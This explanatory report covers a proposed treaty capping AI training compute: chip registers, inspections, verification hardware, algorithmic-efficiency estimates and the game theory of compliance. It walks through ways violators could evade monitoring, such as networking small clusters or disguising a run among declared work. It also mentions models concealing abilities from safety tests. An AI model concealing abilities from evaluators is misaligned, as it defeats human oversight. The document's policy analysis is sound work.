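The next articles bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100 chip, about 10^15 FLOP per second, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Each country has 120 days to find its clusters above this limit and bring them under monitoring. Big data centres can stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters above the limit may have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Governments must update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moves a chip.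 Broken chips count until inspectors have certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them.

Inspectors also track new chips from the factory until they are installed at a monitored site. Plants that can't be monitored must stop making AI chips, and members normally may not sell chips to countries outside the treaty. The treaty's governing council can cap annual production to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. Owners can keep running existing models at monitored sites, but they must switch off any chips whose activity inspectors can't identify.

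Two articles restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of training it outside monitored sites, and improvements to AI chips or their manufacture. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't make AI more capable in general. The technical body can also exempt safe projects from the training limits, and the draft mentions self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates.

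The United States and China start as the only members of the governing council, and each has a veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change expires after thirty days unless the council approves it. The remaining articles protect whistleblowers, provide a way to settle disputes and allow countries to respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

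Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that this plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at once. They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the plan would fail if someone found a kind of AI that needed far less computation. The plan also assumes that existing models are not dangerous to run. If they were, inspectors would have to monitor everything people used them for, which is much harder than spotting a new training run. Verification also could not prevent a country from openly breaking the agreement, and the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

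### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to make the limits on training hard to break. If *n* chips each perform *s* FLOP per second and do useful work for a fraction *u* of the time, a run of *C* FLOP takes *C*/(*n* × *s* × *u*) seconds. Sixteen H100s, each with *s* = 10^15 and *u* = 0.5, need 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, to reach 10^22 FLOP, and about four years to reach 10^24.

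An owner could therefore do a fairly large run in secret, but reaching the forbidden level would be impractical. The margin is smaller if the owner trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. The draft counts each 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so the times fall to about one week and two years, the figures Scher and colleagues give.

The table shows how quickly larger clusters could reach the limits, assuming 16-bit numbers and no loss of efficiency as the cluster grows. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip, roughly what an average American home uses, and exclude cooling.

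| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Power for the chips | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 11 kW | Low |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | 70 kW | Fairly low |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 700 kW | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 7 MW | Good, with help from intelligence services |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | 70 MW | Very high |

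Clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand chips are the most worrying because they are large enough to break the limit within months or weeks but might still escape notice. If smugglers have brought at least 100,000 H100s into China, a secret project would need only 1% of them to complete a forbidden run in 23 days.

A builder could also divide the chips between several sites. Ten clusters of sixteen chips would cost about $5 million and could reach 10^24 FLOP in five months if they worked together perfectly. Around fifty clusters could do it in a month for about $25 million. Each cluster would be legal on its own, but connecting them would be illegal because the draft treats chips that work on a shared task over a network as one cluster. An inspector who found one site might see nothing wrong unless they checked what it was connected to.

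Slow connections make pooling chips harder. In ordinary training, separate groups of chips have to combine their changes to the model after every step. Suppose the model has 50 billion two-byte weights, so each exchange involves 100 gigabytes, and the run has 100,000 steps. Over a link of one gigabit per second, such as a fast home connection, the exchanges alone would take about two and a half years. At 25 gigabits per second, the speed at which the draft starts to count separate machines as one cluster, they would take 37 days.

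Better methods could reduce this delay. If the sites worked independently for 100 steps between exchanges, the home connection would add about nine days instead of two and a half years, although the resulting model might be worse. This is why the draft restricts research on decentralized training as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a very large run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

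A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would probably not produce a superintelligence with the methods of 2025, since developers had already used more computation than that without producing one. The limit is low partly to leave a margin for error. A thousand hidden H100s would need more than six years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would give inspectors and informants much longer to find them.

### Finding the chips

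Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret buildings. Investigators would start with sales records from manufacturers and distributors and compare them with owners' declarations to find undeclared chips. They would need to track old chips as well as new ones, even if the old ones became a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored. A thousand hidden chips would be just as useful to a secret project if the world had ten times as many chips.

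The search would begin with the largest sites. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by the tenth day and above 100 by the hundredth. Registering the remaining clusters, of between 16 and 100, would take about two years. But the draft treaty's own deadline is 120 days, so countries would probably breach it unintentionally for some time.

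Satellites can detect the heat, substations and power lines of a large data centre. A government might hide one inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so inspectors would also visit places such as aluminium smelters. A site with a few hundred chips would not stand out in this way, so investigators would have to rely on intelligence agencies, police stings against smugglers, and interviews with people who might know about it, such as the technicians who install cooling systems.

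Whistleblowers may be the best source, because even a secret state project needs many workers and some of them may fear what they are building. The draft forbids reprisals, cancels any contract that would keep an informant silent, and offers asylum to informants and their families. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests paying them as well. The American securities regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards might work less well in a country whose government watches its citizens closely, where an informant would first have to get out with their family.

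When investigators suspect a site, the draft treaty allows a challenge inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to twenty times a year in each country. The governing council must approve each inspection unanimously, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, gives countries no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. Verification in the two countries that matter most therefore depends heavily on their spying on each other, although a refusal would itself arouse suspicion.

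### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found the chips still have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training. One method is to ask the owner for a complete record of what each chip did, then show that too little time remains unexplained for an illegal run. At a large data centre, even a record that explains 99% of the chips' time could leave enough for such a run. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 560,000 chip-hours at 50% use. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use about 0.6% of them.

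An owner might also hide the run by describing it as something else. Inspectors could check for this by repeating randomly chosen pieces of the declared work and comparing the results. If 0.6% of the pieces were falsely described and repeating a false one always exposed it, about 360 repeats would give a 90% chance of catching at least one. The inspectors would need to use computers that both countries trusted not to leak the owner's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve.

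A cruder method is to make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions in text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group a very slow link to everything outside. The group could still serve users, but it would be of little use in a much larger training run. This would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never have to see the owner's code. However, they would have to guard the cables, and new training methods that needed less communication would make the limit less effective.

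Chips might eventually help inspectors check where they are and what they compute. Each chip could sign messages with a secret digital key, and inspectors could estimate its location from how quickly it replied. Light travels 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time cannot be more than 1,500 km away. But if an owner extracted the key, another device could send the replies while the real chip was used elsewhere. A related proposal would attach a tamper-resistant processor to each chip to record the chip's computations.

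The table gives the state of the main methods, as described by Scher and Thiergart, Scher and colleagues, and Scher.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Whether chips have left | Available now |
| Sales records, satellites and electricity data | Undeclared chips, especially in large clusters | Available now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Secret sites and forbidden research | Available now |
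| Slow links between groups of chips | Nothing directly, but they make large training runs impractical | Small changes to existing equipment |
| AI that reviews a company's code | New training methods | Similar tools exist, but inspectors need proof that they saw all the code |
| Repeating declared work | False records | Needs computers that both countries trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What a chip computed | One version might take under two years to design and test |
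| Secure controls inside chips | Where a chip is and how its owner uses it | Two to five years for a version that resists states |
| Proof of what data a model learned from | Forbidden improvements to training data | Needs more research |

Inspectors on site can make up for much of the missing technology, so an agreement could begin without special hardware if a country lets them count chips, watch the doors and limit the cables. Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's survey still needed years of work. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft a year later, they knew of no significant progress on secure controls inside chips. In June 2026, Scher still listed checking how chips are used among the methods that needed substantial development. A treaty signed soon would therefore involve many visits by foreign inspectors.

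### Restricting research

Limits on chips would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computation. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own.

Fairly few people would need watching. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical. In 2025 the head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive frontier project. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Watching a few thousand experts would slow research a great deal if they are hard to replace, but much less if students could take over their work within a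 few years.

Research leaves fewer physical traces than large-scale training. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at 50% use could do that much in three days. Someone with eight H100s, half the number permitted without monitoring, could therefore do much of the research that the draft forbids.

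Turning the results into a better system is harder. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and some of the most important show their full value only in large models. A secret team would have to test its ideas on a larger cluster, where inspectors would check the code for methods not on the approved list. Scher considers this check especially valuable because it could keep secret discoveries off the world's biggest computers even if nobody found the team. The check would not help if the team also had a large secret data centre, which he considers the hardest problem.

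Scher lists 28 methods that might help verify restrictions on research, intended for different kinds of violators. Known companies could accept resident auditors, as American nuclear power stations have done since 1978, or have an AI read their code and report only what seems to break the rules. Several employees from different departments could sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, which would be easy to arrange but would not stop a determined company. For a secret government project, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seem most useful. Lone researchers might reveal themselves by publishing their results.

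Most people would probably obey the law without being watched, and investors would not want to pay for illegal work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. The remaining research could still matter if it included a well-funded state project with the best people.

AI systems that can do research would make enforcement much harder. A secret project would no longer need scarce experts, who might reveal it, and could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allowed. Scher and colleagues did not think that the AIs of August 2025 were obviously able to contribute this way. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty took effect.

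If AI is already a competent researcher, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors could allow monitored chips to run only approved models, or examine what people ask AI systems to do, but users might disguise their requests, and neither measure would affect hidden chips. Governments could also try to keep the weights of capable research systems away from secret projects, but Scher doubts that companies can protect those weights from the strongest state hackers. These problems are a reason to agree on limits before AI becomes that capable.

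### A looser limit

Aguirre would allow far more than the MIRI draft. His plan would use a hard cap on computation to prevent superintelligence, but would rely mainly on liability and licensing to prevent dangerous AGI. The table compares the two proposals' figures.

| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | 10^24 FLOP for training | 10^27 FLOP for everything that contributes to an AI's output |
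| Limit on running speed | No fixed limit | 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s |
| Where oversight begins | 10^22 FLOP, or more than 16 H100-equivalents | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Research on better general methods | Forbidden or closely monitored | Not one of the plan's main restrictions |
| What remains allowed | Existing models, small training runs and AI for particular purposes | All of these, and new general models that meet the safety rules |

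The two upper limits measure slightly different things. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* defines the total to include computation used to prepare the data, train the model and produce the answer. If another AI generated some of the data, that AI's computation counts too, and the count continues back until it reaches something that a person has significantly changed. This would make it harder for companies to get around the cap by splitting one large run into smaller ones.

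Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from AI that is highly capable, able to act on its own and useful for almost any task. Companies that built such a system would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence, and in some cases their executives could face criminal charges. Milder rules would apply if a system clearly lacked one of the three features. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but does only one job, and a powerful general system might do almost nothing on its own. *Engineering the future*, another chapter, argues that people could still benefit from many other forms of AI, as long as they remained tools.

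A cap of 10^27 FLOP is much easier to police. To reach it within a year, a builder would need about 63,000 H100s at 50% use, and the chips alone would draw 44 megawatts, which would make the building conspicuous. Aguirre expects a handful of large companies to be able to verify the limits, using security features that many chips already have. Scher and colleagues are less confident in those features, because owners could refuse to install the necessary updates and governments could probably break the protection. With a cap this high, inspectors might be able to catch the largest violators without relying on the chips' own reports.

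A higher cap leaves a smaller safety margin. When Aguirre last revised the essay, in March 2025, the cap exceeded the computation used for any existing AI system. He accepts that, unless the cap were quite low, it probably could not prevent an AGI powerful enough to do great damage. Liability would then have to deter companies from building one. It might deter firms with a lot to lose, but it would do little to restrain a government or a reckless group, and no court could compensate humanity for a permanent loss of control. Aguirre says that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm and proposes it mainly because legislators could introduce it before a full system of regulation was ready.

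### Whether FLOP measures danger

Both plans limit computation. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and a threshold can go wrong at either step. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP may differ greatly in capability because one had better data or methods. A small system that is expert in virology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that drives cars. Better instructions or more time to work on each problem can also make a model more capable after training, without adding to its training computation.

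Supporters of compute limits reply that the alternatives are worse for this purpose. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system could do, but nobody can reliably predict that in advance. A system tested after training already exists, so someone could steal it or use it before the results were in. Inspectors can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts and count them while it continues, and American and Chinese inspectors can reach the same total without agreeing about what makes an AI dangerous.

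This justifies using FLOP to decide which projects need attention, but not assuming that everything below the threshold is safe. Other rules can correct some of the errors. Exemptions allow for large projects that do little harm, and Aguirre suggests stricter treatment for small systems with dangerous expertise. Under the MIRI draft, officials would also test legally trained models, so that they could lower the threshold if modest runs started to produce alarming abilities. These tests would miss abilities that a model concealed and anything secret builders had learned to do with the same amount of computation.

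## How long the limits hold as AI becomes cheaper to build

A limit on training FLOP restrains builders only while a dangerous system needs more FLOP than the limit allows, so a fixed limit weakens every year as methods improve. Scher and colleagues accept that by the time governments adopted their draft treaty, a training run at its limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable system, perhaps much more capable, than the same run would have in 2025.

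### The erosion formula

Suppose a system needs *C* FLOP today, the law forbids runs above *T*, and the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years the system needs *C*/*a*^*t*. It slips under the threshold when this equals *T*, which happens after

*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln(*a*) years.

Estimates of *a* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) at about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data.

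The table applies these rates to a system that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, 500 times the draft treaty's limit. The third column shows when sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, could complete the training run in a year at 50% utilization. The last column shows when the run would need no permission.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Under 10^24 FLOP | Within a year's work for sixteen H100s | Under 10^22 FLOP |
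|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 6.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.0 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

Someone willing to break the law would not have to wait this long. A thousand hidden H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so they could complete the run after 3.1 years of progress at 3× a year, or after ten months at 60×.

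Nobody knows how much computation a capable optimizer would need, and 5 × 10^26 is only an illustration. But because the formula uses a logarithm, an error in *C* often matters less than an error in the rate. If the optimizer needed ten times as much computation, the limit would last 2.1 years longer at 3× a year and about seven months longer at 60×.

Governments could lower the limit as methods improved. If methods improved 3× a year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and it would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s can reach 10^22 FLOP in two weeks. If methods improved 60× a year, the limit would fall that far in under fourteen months.

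### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The lowest estimate covers the longest period and the narrowest kind of progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text from Wikipedia and a collection of news articles. They fitted a formula that treats better methods as equivalent to more data and a larger model. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It excludes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering.

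The 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. It placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks, then assumed that

capability = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is the training FLOP, *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *e*^(Δ*b*/*k*). With *k* at 0.168 and Δ*b* at 0.297, the factor is about 6. However, the value of *k* came from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, they gave yearly factors of about 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty ran from 1 to 50.

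MIRI's analysis used a simpler method. Its author took about a dozen scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and measured how quickly the minimum computation used to reach each score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16×, and a weighted average gave about 60×. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×, so a few unusual models can shift the average a lot. The author estimated a rate of 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 200×.

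Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the 2025 benchmark study, took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. He first argued that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. When the author removed both, the average fell only to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, so Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections still stand. Newer models may do well partly because developers train them with popular benchmarks in mind, or because test questions have leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also use more computation every time they answer, which a count of training FLOP does not include.

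Even so, Shah agreed that 3× is too low for this kind of progress. He and the author each predicted the least computation needed, by September 2026, to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model that took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Shah's central guess was 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the author's was 1.9 × 10^23. Both expected that training a model this capable, which would have broken the draft treaty's limit in 2025, would fall well below the limit a year later.

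Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, which run from 1.1× to 300× a year with their margins of error included. Its author guesses about 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Some of the lower estimates agree with each other, but this is only weak support for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of 3× to 4× each measure something different, and that one of them measures the cost of running a model rather than training it.

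How long the limits hold also depends on whether anyone has already built the kind of system they are meant to prevent. MIRI's analysis measures how quickly it becomes cheap to reproduce an ability that somebody has already achieved at great expense. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible, and they can often use the first model to generate training data for their own. If a ban began before anyone had built a capable optimizer, a secret project would have neither advantage. The fastest rates therefore apply best to copies of existing systems, and they probably exaggerate how soon someone could cheaply build the first capable optimizer.

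### How far a ban would slow the erosion

All these rates come from years when AI companies were hiring more researchers, buying more chips and running larger experiments. A treaty that stopped this growth and outlawed much of the research should slow progress, but how much it would do so depends on whether developing new methods requires large experiments.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the efficiency gains that earlier work had measured. Methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models without the main innovations of that period and measured how much more computation they needed. The innovations they tested reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than ten. The total was still below a hundred after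 they included other researchers' findings on improvements such as better data.

Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the most important innovations save more compute in larger training runs. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, and found it about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. When they extended the trend to around 10^22 FLOP, the size of notable models in 2023, they could account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of data it learns from.

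If this is right, a secret team with a few chips would benefit much less from new methods than the published rates suggest. It might also fail to recognize the best ideas, which can look unremarkable in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow how quickly algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly reports that a University of Chicago team reviewed past work and found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. This is compatible with the earlier finding that about half of the innovations in two recent models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, because those innovations may have contributed only small gains.

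The evidence has two weaknesses. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so their figures for 2023 assume that the trend continued up to 10,000 times more compute. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may matter more than model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared models and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small experiments and found that better data had contributed more than better model recipes. Epoch AI points out that AI kept improving over a recent year in which training runs hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by innovations that depend on scale. A ban would struggle to limit progress from better data, since anyone can copy a good dataset and inspectors have no proven way to check which data a model was trained on.

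The draft treaty would also leave room for innovations that need scale, because it permits approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, about a hundred times the size at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the 3,360-fold gain. Within those runs, the main barrier to new methods would have to be the treaty's list of approved techniques.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. The next table uses the 10% figure to give a rough estimate of how long the limit would last, again for the system that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If progress is proportional to effort, the limit lasts ten times as long. But progress might fall by less than effort, because the remaining researchers might be the most productive ones or much of the earlier work might have been duplication. The middle column therefore assumes that progress is proportional to the square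 root of effort, so a 90% cut in effort slows progress by only about 68%.

| Rate before the ban | Time to 10^24 FLOP with no slowdown | With square-root slowdown | With proportional slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 18 years | 57 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 11 years | 35 years |
| 16× | 2.2 years | 7 years | 22 years |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A limit of 10^24 FLOP could last that long only if the research restrictions worked very well. The calculation also ignores sudden jumps. If the necessary computation falls 3× a year, a single discovery that cut it sevenfold would equal nearly two years of progress. The calculation also leaves out AI systems that can do research, which would shorten the time the limits hold.

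### Cheaper chips and scattered sites

Even if methods stopped improving, chips would probably keep getting cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by about 1.3× a year. At that rate, computing capacity equal to sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost $36,000 after ten years and $2,600 after twenty. A forbidden run would still take as many FLOP, but far more people could afford the equipment. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors must either monitor more and more computing power over time or begin with a very broad system. The draft treaty's controls on chip research and manufacturing should slow the fall in price, but people would still know how to build existing chips.

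Violators could also spread a training run over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the draft treaty had not dealt with this threat well enough. MIRI has since added a limit on the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. It estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites.

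The violator would then need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI expects that at least one of the technicians who maintained them would report the operation. That is a good reason to expect the rule to work at first, but the rule would gradually weaken as methods improved. If a project needed 20,000 sites today and methods became three times as efficient each year, it would need about 250 after four years, which a much smaller and more loyal staff could run.

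### Published models and copied abilities

A builder who starts from a published model does not have to repeat the computation used to train it. The draft treaty permits up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on such a model, which sixteen H100s at 50% utilization could complete in about five months. If capable models are already public when a ban begins, a builder may be able to start legally from a point much closer to a dangerous system than the formula implies, because *C* should then count only the remaining computation.

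How long the limits hold depends partly on how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind the best private ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. This is a gap between countries, but several leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish their weights, so open models may not be much further behind. If a treaty also stopped new releases, the best open models anyone could build on would stay at roughly the level the leading companies had reached some months earlier. Each year of delay before the treaty would raise that level, and no later agreement could lower it.

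Companies can also copy a private model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes campaigns to distill its Claude models without permission. It attributes one campaign, with more than 13 million exchanges, to the Chinese company MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected its effort to that model within 24 hours.

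A ban that let companies keep serving their existing models would still allow this kind of copying, although companies could watch for suspicious customers. Copying mainly spreads abilities that some model already has. One reader of MIRI's analysis argued that if the cheap models of 2025 owed their efficiency to distillation, somebody had to train the expensive ones first, so the consequences for regulation are less dire. If a ban prevents the first capable optimizer from being built, nobody can copy it, but a single violation could make many more affordable.

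### The twenty-watt brain

The human brain shows how little hardware general intelligence can need. It runs on about 20 watts, while a single H100 GPU draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create.

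The estimate is very uncertain. Based on what scientists know of the brain's mechanisms, Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, a range that runs from the speed of a games console to that of a hundred H100s. He also thought there was a chance of less than 10% that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP per second, or a million H100s.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how much computation learning requires. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. By this estimate, a person grows from a newborn into a competent adult using roughly as much computation as the draft treaty's limit. Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the total would be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

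The comparison with the brain is imperfect because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain before any individual began to learn, and nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently. One person is also not a capable optimizer, although thousands of copies of a system with human abilities, running faster than a human brain, might be. Still, the brain shows that this level of efficiency is possible, and there is no reason to believe that evolution found the most efficient design.

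A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* suggested that every policy of this kind may stop working below a certain size of training run, because smaller runs can't be policed. If methods and hardware ever approached the brain's efficiency, a dangerous run might fit on machines that families and small businesses own. A permanent ban would then require widespread surveillance of ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by proposing a halt that lasts only until developers can build superintelligence safely, but nobody knows how long that will take.

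## Getting states and companies to accept a ban and keep to it

Even a well-designed limit works only if the governments and companies that could break it decide not to. Believing that AI is dangerous has not been enough to make them hold back. Scher and colleagues note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, while Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. They call this a collective action problem, since each developer might prefer that everybody stopped but would gain little by stopping alone.

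### The race as a game between two developers

Suppose two developers, companies or countries, each choose between holding back and racing to build superintelligence. The winner gains 10 and the loser loses 10. Racing also risks a disaster that harms both equally. The chance of disaster is 10% if one developer races alone and 15% if both do, since competitors in a hurry take less care. The table gives the average result for two estimates of how bad the disaster would be, counting the result as zero if both hold back. The numbers are illustrative.

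| Choices | If disaster costs each side 40 | If disaster costs each side 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, −13 for the other | −3 for the racer, −21 for the other |
| Both race | −6 each | −18 each |

In the middle column, a lone racer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 40, which averages 5. Each side does better by racing, whether the other side holds back (5 rather than 0) or races (−6 rather than −13). Both therefore race, and each ends up with −6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise alone will not stop them from racing.

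In the last column, neither side has a reason to break an agreement first. But a developer who expects the other to race will still race, because −18 is better than −21. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to be racing. Inspections can give both sides that confidence. If the loss from disaster is greater than 180, holding back is better even against a rival who races.

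The estimated probability of disaster matters as much as its severity. If disaster means a loss of 40, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 20%, but a developer who believes the chance is only 1% expects to gain 9.5. Both sides therefore have to see the danger as large. This becomes harder as more developers become able to race. If there are twenty of them, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the danger is negligible, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

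Experts disagree about the danger too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. In the middle column of the table, the race continues even at a 10% risk.

Punishment can make up for some of this optimism. Suppose there is a probability *m* that other countries catch a lone racer, stop the project in time and impose a penalty *F*. In the middle column, racing alone is then worth 5(1 − *m*) − *mF*, so it stops paying when

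*F* > 5(1 − *m*)/*m*.

A severe penalty does little to deter cheating if nobody expects it to be imposed. Here *m* is the chance that others notice the cheating and then act. If *m* is 50%, a penalty of 5 is enough. If *m* is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 45, which is worse than the disaster itself. If the chance of noticing and the chance of then acting are each 50%, *m* is only 25% and the penalty has to exceed 15.

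Timing is a bigger problem for an AI ban than for most agreements, because retaliation after a violation may be impossible. When a country cheats on a trade deal, its partners can retaliate later, and that threat helps deter cheating. Whoever breaks an AI ban and succeeds might gain a permanent lead or lose control of the AI, and either would end the others' chance to retaliate. The others have to find and stop the project before it succeeds.

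The model also treats each side as having a single opinion, but real governments are less consistent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing think divisions within the Trump administration are driving its latest limits on chips. An agreement signed by one faction may not bind the next faction in charge.

### Rewards, penalties and force

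Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead a coalition that most other countries would join once they understood the risk. Members would receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the game above, if membership is worth 6 to each side as long as both hold back, neither has reason to race alone for a gain of 5. Rewards also let governments respond to a country that cheats by no longer supplying it, instead of having to carry out a threat. But someone has to keep providing the rewards for as long as the ban lasts, and the leading country has the most to give up. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up the United States' technological lead and useful AI, and would impose losses on industry and financial markets.

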